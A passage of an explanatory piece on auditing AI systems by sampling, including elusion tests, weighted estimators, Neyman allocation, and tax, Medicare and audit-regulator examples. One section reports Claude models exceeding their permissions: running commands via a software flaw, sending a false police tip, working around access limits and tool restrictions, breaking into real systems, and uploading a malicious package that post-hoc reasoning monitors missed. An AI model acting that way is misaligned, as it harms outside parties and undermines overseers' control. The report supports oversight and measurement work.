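Suppose also that either the AI or the radiologist, but never both, raises a false alarm on 350 of the healthy scans. The two then disagree on 385 scans, which is few enough to reread. Reviewers who judge all 385 correctly will conclude that the AI found 170 of 185 nodules, or 92%, when it found 170 of 200, or 85%. Nobody rereads the 15 scans on which both missed the nodule, because the AI and the radiologist agreed on them.

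A department that treats the report as the right answer gets a different wrong result. It counts the AI as having found 150 of 165 nodules, and it records the 20 nodules that only the AI found as false alarms, even though the AI was most useful in those cases.

To look for the 15, the hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the 9,465 scans on which both saw nothing. Even a radiologist who never missed a nodule would have only a 38% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. The hospital could also review the earlier scans of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, though this may take a year or two.

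### What FAMOS measured

Luis and colleagues wanted to monitor AI products without knowing the right answer for each scan. Besides the distance measure, they tracked how often each product reported a given finding and how often human readers agreed with the product.

For the first of these, the researchers used patients' age and sex to predict the chance p that the product would report the finding on each scan. They then kept a running total to track whether the results fit better with the product behaving as before or with the odds of a positive result having doubled. If p is 10%, each positive result adds 0.60 to the total and each negative result subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while the product behaves as before and to rise if the odds have doubled. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations to set a limit that a stable product would cross about 5% of the time. They used a matching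 chart to check whether the odds had halved.

One product crossed a limit for three findings. It reported one type of lung opacity more often than expected, and calcification of the aortic arch and an unfolded aorta less often. The other product crossed a limit only for masses in the middle of the chest, which it reported more often. With a 5% false-alarm rate per chart, 20 charts of stable findings would produce one signal on average. Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts and accept that some of the signals may be due to chance.

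A chart like this flags a period rather than individual scans, so reviewers still have to choose which scans to read. It also detects only changes, so the line stays steady if a product has missed one tumour in ten since installation.

To measure agreement with the AI, four readers at each trust reviewed 180 scans in ten sessions over three months, accepting the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding. At one trust, the readers were experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, and their agreement showed no trend. At the other, they were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reading around clinical and on-call work. Their agreement rose from about 70% at the start to a little over 80% by the last session in the fitted model (p = 0.020), though no individual reader's chart crossed its control limits.

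The trainees may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have begun to accept its answers too easily (automation bias). Luis and colleagues had no independent diagnoses, so they could not tell which. Either way, a rise in agreement shrinks any audit that covers only disagreements, from 30 scans in every hundred at 70% agreement to 20 at 80%. A department could then report a third fewer discrepancies even though its AI had not improved.

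FAMOS was a simulation on old scans, and some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. Still, it showed that the monitoring can run inside a hospital, with results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after a scan arrives. The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so the distance measure and the drift charts cover only one trust.

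### A random sample of the unflagged cases

Auditors can find out what their rules miss by reviewing a random sample of the cases that no rule flagged. Lawyers do this when they have to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. They use software to pick out likely documents from a large collection, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. They call this an elusion test.

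Suppose the insurer's only rule is to read the high-risk tier. If its reviewers read all 5,000 decisions there, they would find 400 errors and miss the 640 among the month's other 95,000 decisions. If they also read 300 of those 95,000 at random, they should expect to find about two errors, and they have a 13% chance of finding none. If they find none, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% by the rule of three, which still allows about 950 missed errors.

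With 400 errors found and up to 950 missed, the insurer could claim only that its rule catches at least 30% of errors. The true figure is 38%. The sample is informative, but it doesn't support a claim that the rule catches nearly all errors.

If the insurer used the 300 readings on the high-risk tier instead, it would find about 24 errors to correct rather than two. It gives up about 22 corrections a month to learn whether its tiers are any good, which seems reasonable while it has little evidence about them. Once it has several months of results, it could sample fewer unflagged cases each month, provided the system has stayed the same.

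### Why auditors cannot avoid reading excluded cases

The flagged cases cannot show how many errors the rule missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved this in July in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. The paper deals with any first step that decides which items go forward for review, such as a legal search, a screening of medical studies or a compliance check.

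Two imaginary insurers could have the same 5,000 high-risk decisions reviewed, with the same 400 errors found, even if the other 95,000 decisions were all correct at one insurer and all wrong at the other. Because the 5,000 verdicts would be identical, reviewers could not use them alone to calculate the error rate among the decisions they hadn't read.

The paper's second result concerns how many excluded cases auditors must read. Suppose m errors are hidden among N₀ excluded cases and the auditors read n of them at random. The chance that they miss every error is approximately:

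e^(−nm/N₀)

To bring this down to 5%, n has to be about 3N₀/m. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of readings stays in proportion to N₀/m even if the auditors choose each case in the light of earlier verdicts, and even if they also read every flagged case. For the insurer's 95,000 decisions, an exact calculation gives these numbers:

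| Missed errors to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random readings needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 950 or more | 300 |
| 100 or more | 2,800 |
| 10 or more | 24,600 |
| Any at all | 90,250 |

The insurer would almost certainly not get the clean result in the second row, because reviewers would find about 19 of its 640 errors in 2,800 readings. A sample that contains errors can still be used to estimate how many were missed. If the reviewers read 1,000 of the 95,000 and found 7 errors, the exact interval would run from about 270 to 1,370 missed errors.

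Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn against stating missed errors as a share of all cases, because this can make a search look more thorough than it was. For example, if only 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that missed relevant items amounting to at most 0.5% of the collection may have missed half of the relevant items. Auditors who want to report the share of errors caught need to sample both the flagged and the excluded cases, and the paper gives an exact way to combine the two samples.

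### Fixing the rule before reading the sample

All these guarantees require the auditors to fix the flagging rule and the audit procedure before they see the verdicts on the audit sample, since otherwise almost any rule could pass.

Suppose 1,900 (2%) of the insurer's 95,000 unflagged decisions were wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about six errors. The insurer could then add a narrow exception to its flagging rule for each of the six and report that the rest of the sample was clean. It would use the rule of three to claim fewer than about 950 missed errors, when more than 1,800 might remain because the exceptions would catch hardly any errors outside the sample.

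When the insurer finds a gap in its rule, it should improve the rule and then test the new version on a new random sample, because it used the old sample to design that version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the verdicts used to design a rule "design labels" and those used to test it "audit labels", and they keep the two sets strictly apart.

The guarantees also allow the insurer to list several rules before the draw, each wider than the last, such as flagging the riskiest 5%, 10% and 20% of decisions. The insurer can then test all of them on one audit sample and adopt the rule that needs the least reading among those that meet its target. The guarantees also assume that each verdict is correct, and a reviewer who misses errors in the excluded cases will make the rule look better than it is.

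### Anthropic's search for unintended actions

The AI company Anthropic has been searching the records of its Claude models for actions that nobody intended. On 9 October it published some of the results in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases fall into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

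One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip on 18 July, when its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the company found the October cases in a review of model activity that began in July, so it detected the false tip at some point in the 81 days before it told the police.

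Anthropic described a related search in September, in a report on more serious incidents. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems that they had been told were simulated. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of a model's work) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agents found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

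The 141,000 transcripts searched were an incomplete sampling frame because they left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. The incident dated from January, so it had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

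Finding all four again is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the search missed few incidents. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. But they were not a random sample, because earlier searches had found them. Anthropic also knew about them when it ran the wider search, so they were not an independent test of it.

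A random sample of the 472 million excluded transcripts would not settle on its own whether they contain incidents. If a sample of 3,000 contained none, the upper bound would still be about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. Anthropic would have to read over half of the excluded transcripts to rule out four or more incidents. For events this rare, the better argument is that a model cannot break into an outside system without a connection, and a connection should normally leave an address in the transcript. Anthropic could test that assumption by comparing the transcripts with independent network records. A modest random sample would still be worth reading, because it could reveal a common fault in the first-stage filter.

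The second stage can be misled by the record it reads, as can any screen that relies on the same record as the system it checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify the upload as harmless. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

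The October report rates the real-world impact as minimal only for the cases "identified to date", which Anthropic considers much less severe than the break-ins. That is consistent with the September search, which ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity. Neither finding gives a rate of unintended actions, and any cases the searches missed could have had a different impact from the known ones. Сизов reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

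## Estimating the system's error rate from a risk-based sample

Auditors who choose cases by risk usually still want to know how often the system is wrong overall. They can estimate this from the sample if they selected cases partly at random and recorded each case's probability of being selected.

### Reporting the sample's rate as the system's rate

A manager who reported the high-risk tier's 8% as the system's error rate would overstate the true rate of 1.04% nearly eightfold. The mistake is harder to notice when the sample covers every tier and reviewers pick cases at random within each. Suppose they read 600 decisions from the high-risk tier, 300 from the middle tier and 100 from the low-risk tier. They should expect 48, 6 and 0.2 errors, or about 54 in total. Reporting 5.4% as the system's error rate would still overstate it about fivefold, because the high-risk tier supplies 60% of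 the sample but only 5% of the system's decisions.

The unweighted rate also changes whenever the insurer changes how many cases it reads from each tier. If reviewers read 200 fewer high-risk cases and 200 more low-risk cases the next month, the rate would fall from 5.4% to 3.9% with no change in the AI.

### Weighting each case by its selection probability

To correct the estimate, the auditors weight each reviewed case by the number of decisions it represents. The reviewers read 600 of the 5,000 high-risk decisions, so each decision had a 12% chance of selection, and each one they read represents 1/0.12, or 8.33, decisions. The table applies this weighting to a typical month.

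| Tier | Decisions read | Selection probability | Weight | Errors found | Errors × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 600 of 5,000 | 12% | 8.33 | 48 | 400 |
| Middle | 300 of 25,000 | 1.2% | 83.3 | 6 | 500 |
| Low | 100 of 70,000 | 0.14% | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 900 wrong decisions, or 0.90%, which is much closer to the true error rate than 5.4%. The 140 errors missing from this total are in the low-risk tier, where reviewers who read 100 decisions usually find no errors.

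Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let πᵢ be its selection probability. The auditors add up the reviewed cases:

estimated number of errors = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Output i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the total if the auditors select it, which happens with probability πᵢ, and adds nothing otherwise. Over many draws, it therefore adds πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ on average. These averages sum to the true number of errors across all outputs, so the estimate is unbiased. In the low-risk tier, for example, the auditors find 0.2 errors a month on average, and 0.2 × 700 is 140.

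The proof does not require the risk scores to be accurate. If the insurer has put dangerous decisions in the low-risk tier, the weighted estimate is still right on average, though it may vary more from month to month. The formula also works when each case has its own selection probability, as in monetary unit sampling.

Weighting makes little difference when auditors read the same share of every group. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a human audit of automated labels on 19,405 publications from two databases. The researchers drew 1,000 records in proportion to each database's size, so each sampled record represented about 19 publications, and the unweighted rate would have been nearly the same as the weighted one.

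### Two conditions for the correction

Every output must have a selection probability above zero. If the reviewers read 1,000 decisions from the high-risk tier and none from the others, each of the 80 errors has a weight of 5, and the weighted total is 400 errors, or 0.4% of the month's decisions. That is less than half the true rate, whereas the insurer's earlier estimate was nearly eight times too high. The 400 is a good estimate for the high-risk tier, but weighting cannot account for errors in tiers that nobody sampled.

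The auditors must also know each case's selection probability, which in practice means recording it when they draw the sample. If the insurer's risk scores change during the month and the log keeps only the latest score, nobody can later work out what chance a case had of being selected. Nobody can work it out either when a reviewer opens whichever files look worrying.

A similar problem arises when a case can enter the sample by two routes. The insurer may know that a low-risk decision has a 0.14% chance of being drawn, but not the chance that the patient will appeal. It can solve this by reading every appeal, giving each a weight of one, and removing those cases from the list before it draws the random sample. Suppose it reads the month's 100 appeals and finds 60 errors. It then needs the random sample only to estimate the number of errors among the other 99,900 decisions, which is actually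 980.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) uses this arrangement to check a model's labels on passages from company filings. The researchers had already audited 200 passages, chosen to include many that the model had labelled positive or was likely to have missed. They gave those 200 a weight of one, then drew 800 of the remaining 26,079 at random within 150 groups and recorded each group's selection probability.

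### Neyman's allocation

If the auditors are free to choose how many cases to read in each tier, they can choose the split that makes the estimate most precise. Let W be a tier's share of all decisions, p its error rate and n the number of readings it gets. The error rate in the tier's sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The overall estimate multiplies each tier's rate by W, which multiplies its variance by W². The draws in different tiers are independent, so the variances add up:

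variance of the estimate = Σ W²S² / n, where S = √(p(1 − p))

One more reading in a tier reduces that tier's term by about W²S²/n². If the reduction is larger in one tier than in another, the auditors can improve the estimate by moving a reading there. They can gain nothing more once W²S²/n² is the same in every tier, which means that WS/n is also the same. Each tier's readings should therefore be proportional to W × S or, equivalently, to its number of decisions N times S:

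readings in a tier = total readings × (N × S) / Σ(N × S)

This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. For the insurer it gives these numbers:

| Tier | Decisions (N) | S | N × S | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 0.271 | 1,356 | 170 |
| Middle | 25,000 | 0.140 | 3,500 | 438 |
| Low | 70,000 | 0.045 | 3,127 | 392 |

The high-risk tier gets 17% of the readings, which is more than three times its share of decisions but far less than an auditor would give it if the aim were to find errors. When errors are rare, S is close to the square root of the error rate, so a tier with four times the error rate gets only about twice as many readings per decision. The low-risk tier gets 392 readings because it is so large that even a small mistake in estimating its error rate would apply to many decisions.

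The formula applies when every file takes the same time to read. If reading times differ between tiers, the auditors divide each tier's N × S by the square root of its reading time per file, so a tier whose files take four times as long gets half as many readings as it otherwise would.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 readings

The insurer can compare a simple random sample with Neyman's allocation and with the error-hunting split of 600, 300 and 100. The numbers for the random sample are averages, and the last column ignores the finite population correction, which is small.

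| Design | High-risk | Middle | Low | Errors found | Unweighted rate | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 50 | 250 | 700 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.32 points |
| Neyman | 170 | 438 | 392 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.25 points |
| Error-hunting | 600 | 300 | 100 | 54 | 5.4% | 0.38 points |

Neyman's allocation finds more than twice as many errors as the simple random sample, and the insurer would need to read about 1,600 randomly chosen cases to match its precision. Fixing the number of cases read from each tier at 50, 250 and 700 would barely improve precision, leaving the standard error at 0.32 points. The gain comes from reading more cases in the tiers where the outcome is less certain.

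The error-hunting split finds 44 more errors a month than the random sample, and its estimate is about as precise as one from 730 random readings. An insurer whose main aim is to correct decisions might well accept that precision in exchange for correcting more errors that affect patients or payments.

### When one error stands for 700 decisions

The standard error of 0.38 points makes the estimate from the error-hunting split look more stable than it is. Each low-risk decision in that sample represents 700 others, so finding one low-risk error raises the estimate by 0.7 points.

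In about 82% of months, the reviewers will find no errors in their 100 low-risk readings, and the estimate will average 0.9%. In most of the other months, they will find one, and the estimate will average 1.6%. A board that saw the rate rise from 0.9% to 1.6% would probably demand an explanation, even though the only change was one more wrong decision in the sample. The same error would move the estimate by 0.18 points under Neyman's allocation and by 0.1 points in a simple random sample.

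Finding no errors in the low-risk sample also makes the estimate look too precise, because the variance formula gives that tier a variance of zero. The auditors would calculate a standard error of about 0.21 points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. But by the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 3% in that tier, or 2,100 wrong decisions, which would add 2.1 points to the overall rate. The auditors should report this bound for the low-risk tier next to the overall estimate.

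### When the risk tiers are wrong

Neyman's formula requires the error rate in each tier, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. In practice, the auditors use last month's results or a small pilot. Suppose they planned for an error rate of 0.2% in the low-risk tier, but a software update has raised it to 1%, making the overall error rate 1.6%. The table shows how each design performs in this case, along with a compromise halfway between the first and third designs, in which the auditors read 325, 275 and 400 decisions.

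| Design | Standard error if the plan is right | Standard error if the low-risk tier's rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.32 points | 0.40 points |
| Neyman | 0.25 points | 0.40 points |
| Error-hunting | 0.38 points | 0.73 points |
| Halfway | 0.27 points | 0.41 points |

All four estimates are still unbiased, but the error-hunting design becomes much less precise. The halfway design finds about 32 errors when the plan is right, three times as many as the simple random sample, and it loses little precision when the plan is wrong. An insurer with untested tiers would do well to start with the halfway design.

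*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) develops this kind of compromise for sampling guided by a model's predictions of where errors lie. The researchers used sampling rules between uniform sampling and sampling that fully follows the predictions, keeping the number of labels fixed. In a test on US census data, the performance of sampling that fully followed the predictions depended heavily on their quality. The compromise did better than both extremes across predictions of different quality.

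*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulates audits of artificial pools of 4,000 records. In one deliberately difficult case, the researchers changed the true outcomes without changing anything the auditors could see. With about 100 readings, sampling by past errors had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling. A compromise adapted from earlier work had a typical error of 0.056, and its intervals contained the true value 93.4% of the time. The differences are modest, but an auditor would have no warning that past errors had become a poor guide.

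### Weighted sampling in AI evaluation

Researchers who evaluate AI models use the same correction and call it importance sampling. They draw cases from a distribution that favours likely failures, then multiply each result by the case's ordinary probability divided by the probability with which they drew it.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) applies stratified importance sampling to classifiers already in use. The ideal design would sample only the wrong outputs, but that would require knowing in advance which outputs are wrong. The method therefore uses the model's scores as a rough guide. It divides the outputs into strata and, within each stratum, samples the more doubtful outputs at a higher rate. The strata limit the effect of poorly calibrated scores.

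*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is about models that hardly ever fail on a given kind of task. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Ordinary random testing would require about 300,000 answers without a failure to support that rate at 95% confidence. The researchers found that failures were concentrated in certain kinds of test question, so they repeatedly shifted their sampling towards the questions where failures had appeared, and weighted the results.

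They also mixed in some ordinary random questions to limit the weights. If a tenth of all draws come from the ordinary distribution, every case is at least a tenth as likely to appear as in a simple random sample, so no weight can be more than ten times what it would be in that sample. An insurer can do the same by setting aside 100 of its 1,000 readings for a random draw from the whole month. Every decision then has at least a 0.1% chance of selection, whatever its risk score.

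Weights cannot make up for failures that the sampling almost never produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often a fine-tuned language model fails by first exaggerating the effect of the fine-tuning, so that failures become common. In one example, 1,024 outputs from the exaggerated model contained 124 failures. The researchers could weight each failure by how much less likely the real model was to write it. But if the real model also fails in ways that the exaggerated one rarely does, a batch of practical size may contain none of those failures. The weighted estimate also becomes erratic when a few failures carry most of the weight, as with the single low-risk error at the insurer.

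For these reasons the paper uses the weighted estimate only as a check. Its main estimate extends a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from the exaggerated failure rates down to the real model's rate. This estimate is steadier, but it assumes the line stays straight. This method suits testing before release better than an audit of past decisions, because it needs the probability that each model would write a given output.

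*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) comes closer to an audit. It uses a model's scores to choose content for review and weights the results to estimate how much content breaks a platform's rules. It too warns that highly variable weights can reduce precision. An audit report should therefore state the largest weight in the sample as well as the number of cases read.

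### Tax audits that search and estimate at once

The IRS has traditionally used separate risk-based and random audits. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and estimate the tax gap. Stanford HAI's *How an Active Learning System Can Help Close the U.S. Tax Gap* (2020), written when the project began, says that random audits had fallen from a peak of 50,000 to several thousand, and that the IRS did not use the results of regular audits to select later ones.

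The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population of taxpayers, because they knew the outcome of every audit. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns.

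Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model uses 500 values from each tax return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. The program turns the predictions into risk scores. A setting controls how strongly it favours the highest predictions.
3. It groups returns with similar scores into strata.
4. It picks a stratum at random, with a higher chance for riskier strata, then picks a return at random within it. It repeats this until it has used up its audits.
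5. It weights each result by one over the return's selection probability.

The researchers could also set a minimum chance of selection for every stratum, which prevents very large weights. The table compares two versions of the method with three alternatives. Bias is the average gap between the estimated and true adjustment per return, and spread is the standard deviation of that gap across the repeated runs. Both are given as a percentage of the true adjustment.

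| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random picks | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

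With the lower-spread setting, Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, burdened fewer honest taxpayers, and had almost no bias. But the spread of its estimates was 1.7 times that of random selection, so the 600 audits gave an estimate about as precise as 216 random ones would have.

The second and third methods in the table used the model's predictions for the returns that nobody audited, which made their estimates steadier but biased. The typical error of a single estimate, counting both bias and spread, was about 19% for the highest-predictions method, about 10% when that method added some random picks, and about 25% for the lower-spread version of Adaptive Bin Sampling.

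Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they lack a guarantee against bias. Their position is reasonable for a figure that the IRS publishes repeatedly, because averaging several estimates reduces random error but not bias, and nobody knows how large the bias is outside a simulation. An insurer that needs a rough figure for one month might find the steadier estimate more useful, provided that the insurer discloses the model's role.

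The random picks alone could also have given an unbiased estimate, but there were so few of them that its spread was 37.4%, so weighting all 600 audits made better use of the work.

The experiment replayed old audits on a small population, so it cannot show how taxpayers would respond or how the method would perform on all US returns. Several of the researchers worked at the IRS, and the paper reports that the agency was building the results of this and related research into its audit selection.

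### How the IRS changed its research audits

GAO's *Tax Gap* describes how the IRS later redesigned its random audits. For tax year 2019, the IRS chose 4,000 returns by the traditional method and 4,000 with the help of AI models, then dropped the traditional method. GAO does not mention the Henderson study. The new design separates searching from estimating more than Adaptive Bin Sampling does.

The first AI sample has 1,500 returns a year. The models sort returns into groups, partly by how much the IRS might learn from each return about new kinds of underreporting. The IRS then picks at random within every group, so every return has a chance of selection. The second sample has 2,500 of the remaining returns, weighted towards those likely to need a large adjustment. The IRS skipped the second sample for tax year 2020 because of a pandemic backlog.

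The redesign coincided with a large cut in the number of research audits. The IRS did 12,500 to 14,200 of these audits a year from 2007 to 2015 and now plans to do 4,000. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for working people with low incomes, but now has fewer than 500. With a fifth as many returns, the standard error for that group would be more than twice as large, other things being equal. IRS officials told GAO that they were looking for ways to add results from ordinary risk-based audits. Without known selection probabilities, the IRS could not weight those results in the same way and would have to rely on a model.

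According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the selection models work but had paused work on a process for validating them and had not finished its plan for evaluating the new samples. It has also lost people who could do this work. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports GAO's finding that the agency's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

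Johnson, who founded the research programme, says in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that it is still running. But the IRS has delayed its latest update, and its projection for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The public therefore has no estimate by which to judge the new samples.

### Projecting errors in money

When errors can be measured in money, institutions often extend a sample's result to a whole population of payments, which lawyers call extrapolation. When they don't use monetary unit sampling, the large UK audit firms that the FRC reviewed use one of two methods. The ratio method multiplies the share of the sample's value that is in error by the population's total value. The difference method multiplies the average error per sampled item by the number of items in the population.

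Suppose the insurer draws 100 claims at random from 10,000 claims worth $6 million. The 100 claims total $50,000 and contain $2,000 of overpayments. The ratio method gives 4% of $6 million, or $240,000, and the difference method gives $20 per claim × 10,000 claims, or $200,000. The results differ because the sampled claims happened to be smaller than average. The insurer should choose its method before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the more convenient figure.

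### How Medicare reclaims overpayments

Medicare extrapolates from samples of claims to reclaim overpayments from hospitals, doctors and suppliers. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) sets the rules for the contractors that review the claims. They may choose a provider because its billing looks suspicious, but they must then draw a probability sample of its claims. Every claim on the list they sample from needs a known selection probability above zero, though the probabilities need not be equal. The result applies only to that provider's claims in the period under review, so it cannot be used to estimate how often providers in general overcharge.

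Federal law allows extrapolation only after a finding of sustained or high payment error, or after attempts to educate the provider have failed. An error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review is one way to meet the first condition. The provider cannot appeal that finding, but it can challenge the sample's statistical validity.

In most cases, the contractor should demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval instead of the best estimate. Suppose a contractor reads 100 random claims out of 10,000 and finds an average overpayment of $40, with a standard deviation of $120. The best estimate is $400,000. The standard error of the average is $120/√100, or $12, which is $120,000 for all 10,000 claims. The lower limit is 1.28 standard errors below the estimate:

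$400,000 − 1.28 × $120,000 ≈ $246,000

If the contractor read 400 claims and found the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit would be about $323,000. The contractor decides how many claims to read, so it is fair that a small sample reduces the amount it can demand. CMS lets contractors demand the best estimate instead of the lower limit when the sample is very precise and there are sound statistical reasons to do so.

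An auditor checking whether patients are safe should use the upper limit of the interval instead. With Neyman's allocation, the insurer's estimate would have one-sided 90% limits of about 0.72% and 1.36%. The cautious figure would be 720 wrong decisions if the insurer were suing the AI's supplier for compensation, and 1,360 if it were deciding whether to keep using the AI.

The contractors must keep enough records for someone else to repeat the draw, including the list of claims, the random numbers and the seed. A statistician or someone with equivalent expertise must approve the method. Claims with missing records count as overpayments. Underpayments reduce the total, but the list normally leaves out claims that Medicare refused in full.

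### The audit regulator's warning

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, mostly selects audits for inspection based on risk and does not extrapolate from the results. Its *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) states that the selection "does not constitute a representative sample" of the firm's audits. Inspectors also review only parts of each selected audit, generally the riskier ones. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* states that a report gives no assurance that the rest of a firm's work is free of deficiencies.

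The Ernst & Young report shows how much selection matters. It gives the number of audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion and how many of them the inspectors had chosen for risk. The "other" column combines random selections with a few audits chosen by a team that studies current topics.

| Inspection year | Deficient, chosen for risk | Deficient, other | Deficient, all |
|---|---|---|---|
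| 2023 | 19 of 43 (44%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 22 of 59 (37%) |
| 2024 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 1 of 16 (6%) | 18 of 64 (28%) |
| 2025 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |

Over the three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 28% of the audits they chose for risk and 8% of the others. The overall rate of 23% therefore mostly reflects the audits chosen for risk.

The PCAOB also cautions against comparing years or firms, because the mix of audits changes. People compare them anyway, since few other public measures of audit quality exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the deficiency rate across the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. It puts the odds that Ernst & Young's latest improvement was due to chance at 1 in 6,000. Its author suspects that the regulator, under new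 leadership and with a smaller budget, has become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show whether the cause was better audits, softer inspections or an easier mix of cases. Inspectors made 48 risk-based selections at Ernst & Young in each year, but their idea of a risky audit may have changed. The author suggests that Congress ask whether the selection process changed.

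A large enough random sample each year would rule out a change in the mix, although the inspectors could still have become more lenient. The PCAOB selects too few audits at random for this, and it does so to make its selections unpredictable rather than to measure a rate. In 2025 it chose 12 of Ernst & Young's audits at random and found no deficiencies of this kind. Even if those 12 were drawn from all the firm's audits, the upper bound on the deficiency rate would be 22%.

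## Errors made by human reviewers and AI graders

Every estimate so far assumes that the reviewer's verdict is correct. An audit measures how often reviewers disagree with the AI, which may differ from the AI's error rate if reviewers make mistakes. When an AI seldom makes mistakes, even careful reviewers can flag more correct outputs than incorrect ones.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs they catch, and specificity is the share of correct outputs they pass. Suppose the insurer's reviewers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, read 1,000 random decisions. About 10.4 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 8.3 of them. The other 989.6 are correct, but the reviewers wrongly flag 2% of them, or 19.8. They report 28 errors, about 20 of them false, which gives an error rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1.04%.

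| Tier | True error rate | Rate the reviewers report | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 8% | 8.2% | 22% |
| Middle | 2% | 3.6% | 55% |
| Low | 0.2% | 2.2% | 93% |
| All | 1.04% | 2.8% | 70% |

The reported error rate for the high-risk tier is nearly right because the missed errors and the false findings almost cancel out. With these reviewers, they would cancel exactly at a true error rate of 9.1%. An audit would overstate the error rate if the true rate were lower than that and understate it if the true rate were higher. In the low-risk tier, the reported rate is more than ten times too high. High-risk decisions are 40 times as likely to be wrong as low-risk ones, but the audit would show them as less than four times as likely, so the insurer might conclude that its tiers barely separate decisions by risk.

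Weighting cases by their selection probability makes false findings distort the estimate more. In the error-hunting split, reviewers read 100 low-risk decisions, each of which stands for 700. Wrongly flagging about two of them would add about 1,400 errors to the estimate for a month that has only 1,040 actual errors.

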